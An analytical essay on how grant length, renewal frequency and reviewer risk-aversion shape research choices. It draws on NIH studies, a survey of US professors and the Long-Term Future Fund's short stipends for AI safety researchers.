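Azoulay and Greenblatt think reviewers should take risk into account. Scientists may be overconfident about their own ideas, and someone has to reject risky projects that are unlikely to succeed. Public funders also answer to politicians, who may not accept many failures in exchange for an occasional breakthrough. And a bold project that failed can look the same as a bad idea, because neither has produced much.

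They still suspect that the penalty is too large, and offer two pieces of evidence. The first is that the penalty is steeper for new investigators and, on some measures, for novel topics. Reviewers know least about the potential value of such work, so they should learn more from a trial of it, and a sensible funder would be more tolerant there. This argument is reasonable, although new investigators also fail for ordinary reasons such as inexperience in running a laboratory.

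The other piece of evidence comes from patents. If reviewers demand more of risky grants, the risky grants they renew should be better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, papers from grants in the top tenth for pivoting drew about 2.2 times as many patent citations as papers from those in the bottom tenth. But Azoulay and Greenblatt used the same papers to measure risk, so on some measures one very successful paper can raise both a grant's risk score and its patent citations. For extreme tail outcomes, the relationship reversed after they adjusted for the number and quality of papers. The comparison also concerns the average renewed grant, while the case for tolerating more risk depends on grants that narrowly missed renewal.

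A panel can penalise risk even if none of its reviewers dislikes it. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that agencies typically rank proposals by a simple average of scores. A proposal that gets 10, 9 and 4 from three reviewers then loses to one that gets 8 from each, even though two of the three preferred it. Individual reviewers also seem to be cautious. *Peer review* (2022) reports that, in an experiment with invented reviewer comments, a proposal's risks predicted its scores more strongly than its strengths did.

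### What funded grants cannot reveal

The NIH does not normally release applications that it refused, so Azoulay and Greenblatt cannot tell a scientist who applied for a renewal and failed from one who never applied. They think most do apply, because the share of grants renewed in 2015 (36%) was close to the success rate of renewal applications that year (35%). But scientists who pivot may have chosen not to apply. The heart specialist might let the old grant lapse and apply for a new one on gut bacteria, which would look the same in the data as a failed renewal.

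They tried to test whether reviewers penalize scientists less if they had announced a change of direction in the original proposal, and report that the penalty is about the same. But the results printed for those grants are identical to those for the full sample, including the number of grants. This looks like a copying error, so the February version does not answer the question.

The sample also leaves out grants that produced no papers, which probably include the worst failures, and risky proposals that never got a first grant. Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that the true penalty is therefore larger than their estimates. In a policy proposal, Azoulay (2023) suggested that the NIH use its own records to check whether risky first applications are also penalized.

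They describe their results as correlations, not as the effect of risk on renewal. According to a standard statistical check, unmeasured differences between scientists would have to matter at least as much as the measured ones to fully explain the gaps. A real penalty is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain. The size may not matter much for the choice of problems, because a scientist who believes that reviewers punish risk will propose something safer whether or not the belief is correct.

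### When the money comes late

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied grants that the NIH renewed, sometimes late. They call a grant "interrupted" if at least 30 days passed between the end of one funding period and the start of the next. About 20% of R01s renewed between 2005 and 2018 were interrupted, for a median of 88 days. Some gaps occurred because Congress passed the federal budget late, and others because researchers had to apply for renewal two or three times.

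Every laboratory in the study eventually won its renewal, so the comparison is much fairer than one between winners and losers. Tham and colleagues used payroll data from 33 universities to find everyone these laboratories paid in the year before the grant expired, then followed those people through tax records, the 2020 census and publications. Among people whose laboratories' grants expired in the same year, they compared how careers changed in interrupted laboratories and in continuously funded ones. The two groups had been on similar paths beforehand, and the interrupted laboratories with a single R01 had, if anything, published more.

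In continuously funded laboratories with a single R01, the share of people with no US earnings rose from about 4% just before the grant expired to about 12% five years later. An interruption in funding added three percentage points, and the difference lasted at least five years. The table shows the increase in percentage points for each group, and how much of it came from people who were absent from the 2020 census or had stopped publishing.

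| People in laboratories with a single R01 | No US earnings | No US earnings, absent from the census | No US earnings, not publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Postdocs and graduate students | 6.1 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Other staff and undergraduates | 2.6 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Faculty | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

About half of the people who lost US employment because of a funding interruption seem to have left the country. Among postdocs and graduate students, the share was about 70%. Nearly all of those trainees also published less. Faculty, many of whom have permanent contracts, were largely unaffected.

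Some of the other departures happened sooner than they otherwise would have. An interruption immediately lowered the chance of working at a US university by five percentage points, but after two years people in continuously funded laboratories had left at a similar rate. Among people who stayed in US employment, those in interrupted laboratories earned about 20% less on average than those in continuously funded ones. They were more likely to move to another university job but no more likely to move to industry, so their lower earnings probably reflect worse or less stable academic jobs.

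Interruptions of more than 90 days had no stronger effects than those of one to three months, perhaps because nobody in the laboratory knew how long the wait would be. Tham and colleagues interviewed six laboratory heads. One described a technician who had already taken another job when the money came. Another worked at a university that had to warn staff six months ahead if their funding was not secure. People in continuously funded laboratories must often have worried about renewal too, so comparing them with interrupted laboratories does not measure any harm the uncertainty did to both groups.

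In laboratories with several R01s, funding interruptions had no measurable effect on employment. The laboratory head could pay salaries from another grant until the renewal arrived. One interviewee said a laboratory with a single R01 is "really exposed to the vagaries of the funding cycle".

Like a postdoc in a single-grant laboratory, an independent researcher on a stipend has no permanent contract and no second grant to draw on. But the NIH numbers probably don't apply to alignment researchers, who often have skills that companies pay well for. A funding gap may therefore raise their earnings rather than lower them. Some will leave their project but stay in the field by joining a company's safety team or a nonprofit. Their field then loses less than biomedicine does when a postdoc leaves research altogether.

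### The arithmetic of repeated renewals

R01 holders face a renewal every four or five years. Over five years, a researcher on six-month grants needs ten grants and so faces nine renewals. A researcher on one-year grants faces four, and one on a five-year grant faces none. If each renewal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* succeed is *p* to the power *n*.

The table assumes that *p* is 0.8, a round number chosen for illustration and not an estimate from any fund's records. The last column assumes that risky work lowers the chance at each renewal to 0.73, a drop of seven percentage points, which is about the size of the NIH's gap for pivoting.

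| Grant length | Renewals in five years | Chance of an unbroken run | Average time to the first refusal, up to five years | Chance of an unbroken run with risky work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9 | 13% | 27 months | 6% |
| One year | 4 | 41% | 40 months | 28% |
| Five years | 0 | 100% | 60 months | 100% |

A fund that approves most renewals can still offer researchers very little security. To give people on six-month grants the same 41% chance of unbroken funding as people on one-year grants, it would have to approve about 91% of renewals. Frequent renewals also increase the effect of any penalty for risk. A penalty of seven percentage points per renewal cuts the chance of unbroken funding by about a third on one-year grants and by more than half on six-month grants. A researcher who plans to spend five years on a risky agenda therefore has more reason to abandon it when funded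 by six-month grants, even if reviewers are no harsher.

In practice, a researcher's chances are correlated from one renewal to the next, because some researchers are better than others, or better known to the fund. More of them therefore get through a long series of renewals than if each renewal were independent. If half have a 95% chance at each renewal and the other half 65%, the average is still 80%, but about 33% of the group would get through nine renewals, nearly all of them from the stronger half. Frequent renewals can therefore help a fund find its best people, provided it doesn't simply choose those whose work is least risky.

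Delays, however, lower the chance of continuous funding. If a small fund paid late as often as the NIH, after 20% of successful renewals, a researcher it never refused would have only a 13% chance of getting through nine renewals without a gap of a month or more. If each renewal had an 80% chance of approval and, once approved, an 80% chance of prompt payment, the chance would be about 2%, or 17% with one-year grants, which require fewer renewals.

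The 100% figure for a five-year grant assumes that the funder pays what it promised. This has become less certain at the NIH since both datasets ended. Ginexi told a US House committee that the agency had terminated or suspended at least 5,468 grants by April 2026 (*Ginexi Written Testimony*, 2026).

A fund that decides on each renewal well before the money runs out can prevent most gaps without lengthening its grants. R01 holders usually start applying about a year before their grant ends, when they have three or four years of work to show. But a decision made two months before the end of a six-month grant would be based on at most four months of work.

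## Grant length and grant size: a survey experiment with US professors

A researcher with a longer grant has to renew it less often, but may not choose to work on different things. Existing grants are poor evidence on this because the long ones also tend to be large. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, looked at about 222,000 grants to major US universities and found that each extra year came with roughly $500,000 more. Fewer than 1.5% of the grants lasted over six years and paid less than $1m. The Howard Hughes awards are also both long and large.

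Myers and Tham, both at Harvard Business School, asked professors how hypothetical grants of randomly varied length and size would change their research. A trial with real money would be expensive, as the median grant at the professors' universities is $300,000 over three years.

### Five ways to use a grant

Between October 2022 and March 2023, Myers and Tham emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 universities. Their final sample was 4,175 professors who do research, in fields from medicine and engineering to history. Myers and Tham asked each one to imagine suddenly receiving a grant of between $100,000 and $2m for any research they liked. The grant lasted between two and ten years and could not be extended. The professor then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would make possible.

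The table shows how many professors picked each change. The other columns give the effect, in percentage points, of doubling a grant's length or size, calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates. Bold figures remain statistically significant after adjustment for the number of comparisons.

| Change in research | Professors who picked it | Grant twice as long | Grant twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
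| Expand ongoing projects | 61% | +1.2 | **+1.8** |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | **−3.9** | **−1.7** |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Increase accuracy or reliability | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Each professor had to pick exactly two options, so a rise in one row means a fall in another. The experiment shows what professors would prioritize but doesn't measure how much work they would do.

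Professors cared less about speed when they had more time or more money. Myers and Tham infer that much of the racing in science is competition for funding.

Accuracy was the least popular choice, and neither grant length nor grant size had a detectable effect on it. The data are consistent with a gain of at most about three points from doubling a grant's length. Myers and Tham conclude that researchers neglect accuracy because they are rewarded too little for it, not because they lack the resources. If alignment researchers are similar, longer grants alone will not lead to much more checking of results, and funders who want more of it will have to pay for replication directly.

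All these effects are small. In 2015 the NIH introduced a grant called MIRA, which is about 30% longer and 15% smaller than an R01. Myers and Tham estimate that such a change would shift the share of professors choosing any given option by about one percentage point. To shift it by ten points, grants would have to differ by about eight years in length, $2m in size, or both.

Some professors may have exaggerated their appetite for risk, since they had nothing at stake when they answered. But they would have done so whether their imaginary grant was long or short, so this would not create a difference between the two. Inattention is a bigger worry, because someone who skims past the grant's terms gives the same answer whatever they are, which makes real effects look smaller. Most respondents seem to have taken some care, since the salaries they reported matched public records fairly well (a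 correlation of 0.75). Only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey, although their publication and grant records resembled those of the people who didn't.

### Small grants, small teams and new directions

Professors with larger imaginary grants more often chose to expand their existing work and less often chose a new direction. The evidence for expansion is stronger, as the link between grant size and new directions is not statistically significant after the adjustment. Even a cut from $2m to $100,000 would raise the share choosing a new direction by only about five percentage points.

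Myers and Tham suggest that new projects need scarce inputs, such as a postdoc with the right training. A little money is enough to try an idea, but expanding it quickly becomes expensive. Professors with larger grants also planned to spend a smaller share on other people's salaries and a larger share on their own salary and training.

Some studies of published research also favour small grants. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) used Canadian data to compare one researcher who had twice the average funding with two who had average funding. The richer researcher's best article could expect 58% more citations than the best article of one average researcher, but 14% fewer than the best article from the pair, because researchers vary so much that at least one of the pair usually did well. Two small grants also yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one large one.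 *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* (2023) reports a similar pattern in Japanese life science and medicine. Individual researchers started more emerging topics with larger grants, but the smallest grants produced the most emerging topics for the money.

*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) lists several arguments for concentrating money, including that past performance predicts future performance well, some facilities are too expensive for a small grant, and small groups may lack the critical mass for productive exchanges.

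A small grant to a university scientist usually adds to a salary, whereas an independent researcher's stipend has to cover living expenses. If two researchers each need $5,000 a month, $60,000 will support one of them for a year or both for six months. Giving more people smaller stipends therefore gives each of them less time. Evidence that small grants work well for salaried scientists does not show that short grants work well for people without salaries.

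Another common argument for backing individuals comes from research on team size. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products using a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite a paper without citing its references. A 2017 preprint of this work, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, found that solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes and adjusted for its content. Computer science and engineering were among the few exceptions, perhaps because the data left out conference papers,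 which are important in those fields.

Grants may remove whatever advantage small teams have. Wu and colleagues found that small teams were no more disruptive than large ones among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged funding from major government agencies. Reviewers may have chosen cautious proposals, applicants may have written cautious proposals to please them, or the teams may have felt bound to a plan they would otherwise have dropped.

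*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) disputes the basic finding and attributes it largely to the length of reference lists. Large teams cite more references. If a paper has 50 references instead of five, a later author who cites it is more likely to cite one of them too, which lowers the paper's disruption score regardless of its content. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references until the lists were similar in length across team sizes, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. It also rose on a new measure that scores a paper against each reference separately and averages the results.

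In the same month, Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) defended the original finding in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They object that the new measure gives a paper's most important source no more weight than a minor one. A reference with fewer than half as many citations as the paper itself can never produce a negative score, and most papers cite many minor works. One of their examples is a Nobel-winning paper that extended another group's discovery from rubidium atoms to sodium. It scores −0.55 on the original measure, which suits a paper that develops an existing idea, but +0.61 on the new one.

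Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that larger teams still wrote more of the least disruptive papers. This supports the claim that large teams develop existing ideas. But it does not show that small teams write more of the most disruptive papers, which is the claim that matters for funding individuals, so for now the disruption data are a weak argument for small grants.

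### Longer grants and job security

On average, grant length had no detectable effect on professors' willingness to take risks. Myers and Tham then used a machine-learning method to search for groups that responded differently. The best predictor of these differences was tenure, the permanent post US universities give professors who pass a review after some years.

In a separate analysis of the same answers, doubling a grant's length raised the share of tenured professors who chose riskier projects by about three percentage points, but lowered it by nearly four points among other professors. With an average grant, 59% of tenured professors would choose riskier projects, compared with 47% of the others.

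Myers and Tham suggest that professors without tenure may face evaluations so soon that a somewhat longer grant makes no difference to them. That could explain a lack of effect, but not why longer grants made this group more cautious. Chance may have played a part, because a search through dozens of characteristics will turn up some patterns by luck. The evidence for a difference between professors with and without tenure is stronger than the evidence that longer grants made those without tenure more cautious.

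Longer grants encouraged risk-taking least among professors outside the tenure system. Myers, Tham and colleagues (2023) report in *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* that these professors' contracts last about two and a half years on average, which makes them the respondents most like independent researchers. But Myers and Tham randomly assigned the grants but not tenure. Tenured professors also tend to have better reputations and more resources, and either could explain why they respond differently.

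In *Funding model and creativity in science*, Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018) found that status also affects what Japanese scientists do with real money. Japanese universities traditionally gave each professor's unit a non-competitive research allowance of about $25,000 a year, and scientists could compete for project grants as well. Wang, Lee and Walsh asked 1,399 academics how they had paid for the project behind one of their papers. They counted a project as competitively funded if at least 25% of its money came from outside the university.

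They measured a paper's novelty by looking at which journals it cited together. A paper that cites both a physics journal and a nursing journal scores higher than one that cites two physics journals, because few other papers make that combination. The table gives the difference in novelty between competitively funded papers and those that relied on the allowance. The standard deviation of the novelty score across all papers is about 2.1.

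| Lead researcher | Difference in novelty with competitive funding |
|---|---|
| All | +0.35 |
| Associate or full professor | +0.60 |
| Assistant professor | −0.34 |

Competitive funding was associated with more novel work among senior researchers but not junior ones. When they relied on the allowance, assistant professors wrote more novel papers than senior researchers. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for women, though women led only 5% of the projects. The difference between the most prestigious universities and the others was not statistically significant.

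Wang and colleagues tried to find out whether reviewers had turned down junior researchers' novel ideas (a selection effect) or whether winning a grant had made junior researchers more conventional (a treatment effect). If a project went exactly as planned, the grant presumably did not change it, so any difference in novelty should come from selection. Junior researchers had a novelty disadvantage in these projects and a larger one in projects that had changed course. This suggests that both effects occurred, but Wang and colleagues admit that the test rests on "perhaps heroic assumptions".

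The Japanese allowance did not depend on past results, so a junior scientist could try something odd without risking next year's money. A longer project grant only postpones that risk. Together with the tenure result, this suggests that researchers care more about being able to count on continued support than about the length of any one grant. However, the Japanese study concerns novelty, and novel work is not always risky.

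European evidence looks more favourable to grants for young researchers. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Veugelers et al., 2025) found that early-career winners of European Research Council grants were more likely than unsuccessful applicants to do risky research, but found no such effect among advanced researchers. However, comparing winners with unsuccessful applicants doesn't show the effect of grant length. A first grant may free a young scientist to take risks even if adding two years to it would change little.

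### What an extra year is worth

In a second thought experiment, a donor offered each professor a shorter grant of a stated size or a longer one, and the professor named the amount that would make the longer grant equally attractive. The shorter grants averaged $782,000 over 3.5 years, and on average professors would have accepted $607,000 over eight years instead.

To put a price on time, Myers and Tham assume that a grant of amount *A* and duration *D* has a value proportional to *A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ), where γ measures how much money matters relative to time. Their estimate of γ is 0.77, so a 1% increase in money is worth more than three times as much as a 1% increase in length. If a grant pays *A*₁ over *D*₁ years, the equally attractive amount over *D*₂ years is

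*A*₂ = *A*₁ × (*D*₁ / *D*₂)^((1−γ)/γ), where the exponent is about 0.3.

The average professor would therefore give up about 19% of a grant to double its length. An extra year on the average short grant is worth about $57,000, or 7% of its funding. Excluding the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time lowers the figure to about $34,000. Myers and Tham summarise the value of an extra year as roughly $50,000.

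Professors who are younger, more cautious or raise little money per hour of effort value grant time more. Myers and Tham combined five such traits to divide the sample into fifths by how much they should value time. An extra year was worth about $71,000 to the top fifth and $44,000 to the bottom fifth.

The researchers conclude that the terms of a grant probably affect who applies more than what the winners do. For example, by their formula, the average professor would give up about 8% of a grant to make it 30% longer, but the NIH's MIRA grant reduced funding by 10–20%. MIRA should therefore appeal mainly to people who value stability more than most, or who like its greater flexibility and lighter paperwork. Early on, some scientists were happy to accept less money for more stability, while others feared they would have to lay people off.

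This conclusion is plausible, but the survey tests it only indirectly. The professors did not have to decide which grants to apply for, so Myers and Tham inferred the effect on applications from differences in stated preferences. A fund that lengthens its grants to encourage bold research may instead attract applicants who are more cautious, because the most cautious third of professors valued an extra year at about $63,000, compared with $52,000 for the least cautious third.

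### From professors to people on stipends

The professors in the survey earned about $157,000 a year on average, of which only about $25,000 came from grants. They also had an average of $431,000 in guaranteed research funding for the next five years. One more grant, whatever its length, would not change their security much, which may be one reason the effects in the survey were small.

The amount of grant money professors would give up for more time does not apply to independent researchers, who usually have no other income. Suppose a fund offers $60,000 for 12 months. By Myers and Tham's formula, the average professor would be just as happy with about $49,000 for 24 months. An independent researcher on the longer grant would have to live on about $2,000 a month instead of $5,000. Even among professors, those who drew a larger share of their pay from grants would give up less money for extra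 time, perhaps because they needed the money to cover their salaries.

The shortest grant in the experiment lasted two years, four times as long as a six-month stipend. Myers and Tham model every doubling of length as having the same effect, so going from six months to a year would matter as much as going from five years to ten. That seems unlikely, because a nine-month project fits into a one-year grant but not a six-month one, while five years is already more than enough for it. Differences in length may therefore matter more among very short grants than the survey suggests.

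The tenure result's implications for independent researchers depend on why tenure matters. If professors without tenure ignore a grant's length because their next evaluation will come first, independent researchers should respond to length more strongly than those professors do, because the evaluation they worry about most is usually the renewal, which a longer stipend postpones. If tenured professors respond to length because they have a reputation to fall back on, a longer stipend will have little effect on a newcomer who has none.

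Both explanations are probably partly right. If so, extending a newcomer's stipend from six months to a year should reduce the hurry to produce results but lead few people to choose riskier problems, because they will still be judged within the year. Several guaranteed years, or a job to return to, should encourage more risk-taking, mainly among people who already have a good record. A fund could test this by randomly assigning six-month and one-year stipends to the applicants it accepts, so that stipend length would not affect who applied. If newcomers with a full year chose clearly riskier problems than those with six months, the first prediction would be wrong.

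## The Long-Term Future Fund: small stipends from 2017 to 2026

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) published long lists of its grants, usually with a sentence about each. These lists show how long its stipends lasted and who got the longer ones, but there is no sign that the fund ever assigned stipend lengths at random.

From 2017 to 2026 the LTFF made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35m, according to EA Funds, an average of about $42,000. Its remit was the long-term future of humanity, so it also paid for work on pandemics and other catastrophes, but AI came to dominate its later grants. Two detailed payout reports cover January 2022 to March 2024. The first, *April 2023*, by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), runs to the end of April 2023, and the second, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, covers the next 11 months.

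| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Total paid | $12.16m | $5.36m |
| Average grant | $37,000 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |

The fund received roughly 75 applications a month in both periods. It became more selective because it had less money, paying out about $490,000 a month in the later period, down from $760,000.

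People who needed a small grant had few other funders to apply to. A commenter on *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* (2023) calculated that the LTFF's median AI safety grant in 2022 was $19,000, while Open Philanthropy's was $239,000. The commenter suspected that a well-known organisation could get $1m from Open Philanthropy more easily than an individual could get $10,000 from the LTFF, because both grants take similar work to evaluate and the organisation is easier to trust.

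### How long the stipends lasted

The table below counts stipends in the 2023–24 payout report, defined here as grants whose description gives a length and which paid someone to do research or learn how to do it. Two of these stipends went through an organisation on behalf of a named researcher. The count leaves out grants for university degrees, new organisations, community work, communications, travel and equipment. Two people who received separate grants for the same project count as two stipends.

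| Length | Interpretability | Other technical AI safety | AI governance | Biosecurity and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 months | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 months | 1 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 months | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| 5 months | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 months | 18 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 30 |
| 12 months | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **28** | **29** | **9** | **3** | **69** |

The lengths come directly from the descriptions, but classifying the topics took some judgement, and three or four stipends could fit in either of the two technical columns. About 91% of the stipends lasted six months or less, and the average length was a little over five months. The median six-month stipend was $40,000, though some included computing costs.

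Fund managers commonly aimed to pay about 70% of what a person could earn for similar work in industry. Oliver Habryka, a fund manager who also runs the discussion site LessWrong, thought self-employed people generally needed 20–40% more than employees because they pay for things like their own health insurance.

No stipend in the table lasted more than a year, but the fund sometimes made longer grants. The lists in *April 2023* include six of these, among them two years of research on the risks of large AI models ($209,501) and 18 months of work on an agenda about corrigibility, or whether an AI system lets people correct it ($30,000). Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 to cover half of her stipend for two years, while a research institute paid the other half. Habryka found her work too technical to judge directly and relied mainly on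 references. A later list of lightly fictionalised borderline applications that the fund published for donors includes three years of doctoral work for $175,000.

Researchers could also receive several short stipends in a row. The fund paid Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years. At least 17 of the 69 stipends in the table went to people who had already received an LTFF grant since the start of 2022. Five of the six year-long stipends went to such people, and the sixth was anonymous. In 2022, when money was easier to get, the fund had also given year-long support to people entering the field, including $96,000 for one person to train in technical alignment and $60,000 for a philosopher to switch fields. By 2023–24 it seems to have kept year-long support mostly for people it already knew.

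Four consecutive six-month stipends pay as much as a two-year grant, but give a much shorter grant horizon.

### How the fund decided

One fund manager studied each application and scored it from −5 to +5. In principle, a score of zero meant that the grant would do no more good than burning the money. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund explained that it scored applications precisely only when they were near this threshold, because the decision on the others was obvious.

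The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, when the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to the field's donors, made money scarcer. The fund then raised it to 2.5, and to 2.9 by August 2023. By the spring of 2024, donations had recovered enough for the fund to lower the threshold to roughly its early-2023 level. Bergal and colleagues estimated that the increase to 2.5 alone would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

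If three managers scored an application 4, 2 and 2, its average of about 2.7 would have passed in March 2023 but failed in September. Someone on a six-month stipend could therefore lose a renewal even if their work was as good as before, because renewals depended on donations to the fund as well as on the grantee's results.

The fund could do little to protect them, because its own funding horizon was even shorter. On 3 July 2023 it held about $993,000, roughly one month's spending at the rate it wanted to maintain, and it had put on hold about 40% of the grants above its funding threshold. It evened out its spending over months but generally not over years, partly because donors had complained about funds that were slow to spend their money, and partly because it preferred to let donors decide how much to give each year.

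A higher threshold could also make the fund less forgiving. To show donors what their money would buy, the fund invented representative applications and ranked them by how much it would need to raise over six months to fund each one. With $5m, it could support a recent graduate for nine months of work with a senior researcher. It would need $7.5m to fund a computer scientist whose earlier training grant had brought no substantial results and who now wanted a year to try a more theoretical subject. This applicant would have passed at a threshold of 2.0 but not at 2.5. In Manso's terms, the fund became less tolerant of early failure as donations fell. This is only one invented case, though, and a manager might reasonably take poor first results as a sign of low ability.

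The same list suggests that asking for a longer grant did little to hurt the strongest applicants' chances. Even with a budget of only $100,000, the fund would have paid a highly recommended doctoral graduate $55,000 to spend a year looking for new ways in which advanced models fail.

### One enthusiast over a lukewarm consensus

Averaging scores tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes, as Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader pointed out about public agencies. The LTFF tried to correct for this by leaning towards funding a grant when one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral. Zhang and colleagues explain that a grant that excites one person is more likely to be a big success than one that everyone is merely content with.

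The fund's managers disagreed about a $99,330 grant to a group that maintains websites for people new to AI safety. The manager in charge strongly supported it, but two others who examined it closely doubted that it was good enough. The managers put it to a vote and it passed. Another manager described giving a low but positive score to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could outvote him.

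Habryka even supported work whose direction he thought was wrong. He helped fund the researcher Alex Turner several times, although most of Turner's research directions didn't excite him, because Turner kept finding more in them than Habryka had expected. Habryka thought it was more important to reward "someone producing work that shows that I was at least partially wrong" than to reward work whose value he was already sure of.

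This attitude should make it easier to propose something odd, as long as at least one manager understands the idea well enough to be enthusiastic about it.

### Becoming legible

John Wentworth, an independent researcher who received several LTFF grants, described how applicants could win the managers over. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he passes on a rough model from Habryka, in which a successful applicant usually needs one of three things:

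- an application that clearly shows an understanding of the alignment problem and a real strategy for working on it
- a reference from someone the fund managers know and trust
- public writing, such as posts on LessWrong, that shows the same understanding and strategy

Good applications of the first kind were rare, partly because people wrote them as if for an academic committee. Habryka wished applicants would write as if they were emailing him about their plans. Newcomers rarely knew anyone the managers trusted, so Wentworth advised them to write publicly, with plenty of examples, about which problems matter most and how they would solve them. This writing could also eventually bring them references.

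Wentworth said each application took him about a day and he got an answer in about a month, but much of the work came before he applied. He quit his job in late 2018 and got his first grant in late 2019. He guessed that someone with his background who already knew what they wanted to do might need a few months to read, choose a strategy and publish some posts. A fund that accepts short applications may therefore still favour people who can afford a few months without pay.

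People without credentials could get funding on the strength of their public writing, which a university or the NIH would rarely allow. But relying on public writing probably favoured problems whose importance is easy to explain in a post. It also gave grantees a reason to post results early and often, since those posts would support their next application.

### How the fund influenced topics

Interpretability accounted for 28 of the 57 technical stipends in the table. The managers then raised their bar for mechanistic interpretability. They now considered it less neglected by other funders and employers, partly because of progress by the fund's own grantees. They called the increase mild to moderate and hoped it would encourage work on other agendas.

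Interpretability's share of the fund's technical stipends fell from 19 of 34 in May to December 2023 to 9 of 23 in January to April 2024. These numbers are small, and the mix of applications may also have changed. Applications certainly affected how many grants went to AI policy. When a reader asked why there were so few, a fund manager answered that few people applied, probably because that field already had organisations able to hire junior staff.

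Hendrycks blamed grantmakers for part of the surge of interest in interpretability. The LTFF's grant lists partly support him, since the fund paid for a good deal of this work, but they also show that it tried to correct the imbalance.

Because stipends were short, such corrections took effect quickly. Nearly all grantees were funded for six months or less, so a new funding bar would affect most of them within half a year, whereas a fund with five-year grants would have to wait for them to run out. But a researcher halfway through an interpretability project now faced a harder renewal for reasons unrelated to the quality of the work.

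No grant description in the 2023–24 lists mentions replicating a result. One description in the earlier lists does. It is for a three-month, $5,300 training stipend for a mathematician who planned to replicate an interpretability paper while learning the field. Applicants wrote most of these descriptions themselves and kept them short, so some replication may have gone unmentioned. Still, they evidently did not think offering to check someone else's result was a good way to win a grant.

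The fund did pay for some consolidation. It gave $50,000 for open-source interpretability tools and $40,000 to turn finished forum research on steering models into academic papers. The managers thought academic criticism would make the field more rigorous.

### The case for short stipends

A short stipend is a cheap way to find out whether an unknown person is good at research. The LTFF paid one applicant $9,057 to spend two months testing their suitability for alignment work and choosing a direction, and asked for a written reflection at the end. Such tests can help a fund support more good researchers with the same money. Suppose that a third of newcomers are good researchers and that each newcomer costs $40,000 for six months. With $1.2m, a fund could support 15 people for a year, including five good ones. Or it could support 20 people for six months and renew the best ten, which would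 fund all six or seven good ones for the full year.

The gain comes entirely from the fund's ability to tell which researchers are good. If it chose the ten renewals at random, it would get no more work from good researchers than with 15 year-long stipends. The example also assumes that good researchers stay, and that the prospect of a review does not push them towards safe projects.

Another argument for short stipends is that they leave people free to change direction. A long grant can make people feel obliged to continue with their original plan. If everyone has to reapply each year, continuing takes as much paperwork as switching, so people may be more willing to drop a project that isn't working. Some fund managers also worried that independent research suits certain people badly, and a short stipend gives those people a natural time to leave.

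A funder can avoid much of this problem by letting people on long grants change projects, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute does. Grantees may also return money they do not need. Gabriel Mukobi, whom the LTFF supported through a master's degree, graduated a term early and did not need the whole grant.

The simplest reason for the short stipends is probably a shortage of money. At $40,000 per six months, supporting one person for two years costs as much as four six-month stipends. In 2023 a potential donor asked why the fund did not go further by paying half of each stipend immediately and deciding on the rest three months later, when it might have more money. Fund managers objected that a 12-month grant was already hard on independent researchers. They expected that with only three months of funding, many would spend much of their time looking for jobs and some would leave for universities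 or companies. These objections also apply, less strongly, to six-month stipends.

The last argument for short grants is that AI may soon change the field beyond recognition. If there were a 20% chance each year that new AI systems would make an agenda pointless, a one-year project would have an 80% chance of finishing in time and a five-year project only 33%. That is a good reason to prefer short projects, but a weaker reason to prefer short funding commitments. A researcher with five years of secure funding can still do five one-year projects, and can drop any of them when a new model comes out. Urgency doesn't require short grants either, because a fund can spend its money quickly by making a few long ones.

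### The case for two to five years

Supporters of longer grants have proposed terms of two to five years, especially for people with good records. They point out that some researchers have applied every year and never been refused. A longer grant would cost the fund little extra, because it would have paid these researchers anyway, and it would save both sides time.

Saving applicants time is a fairly weak argument for avoiding renewals at the LTFF. At a day per application, ten stipends over five years would take ten working days. Evaluators have more to gain, because the LTFF's managers mostly worked part-time and received about 75 applications a month. Each avoided renewal left them more time for applicants they knew nothing about.

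Job security is a more serious concern. People tend to value it more as they get older, particularly if they want children. A field that offers only short stipends will therefore lose some of its experienced researchers. Grantmakers may underestimate this because they usually have steady jobs. Longer grants could save money if researchers would accept less in return, as the professors in Myers and Tham's study would, but people on stipends have little to spare.

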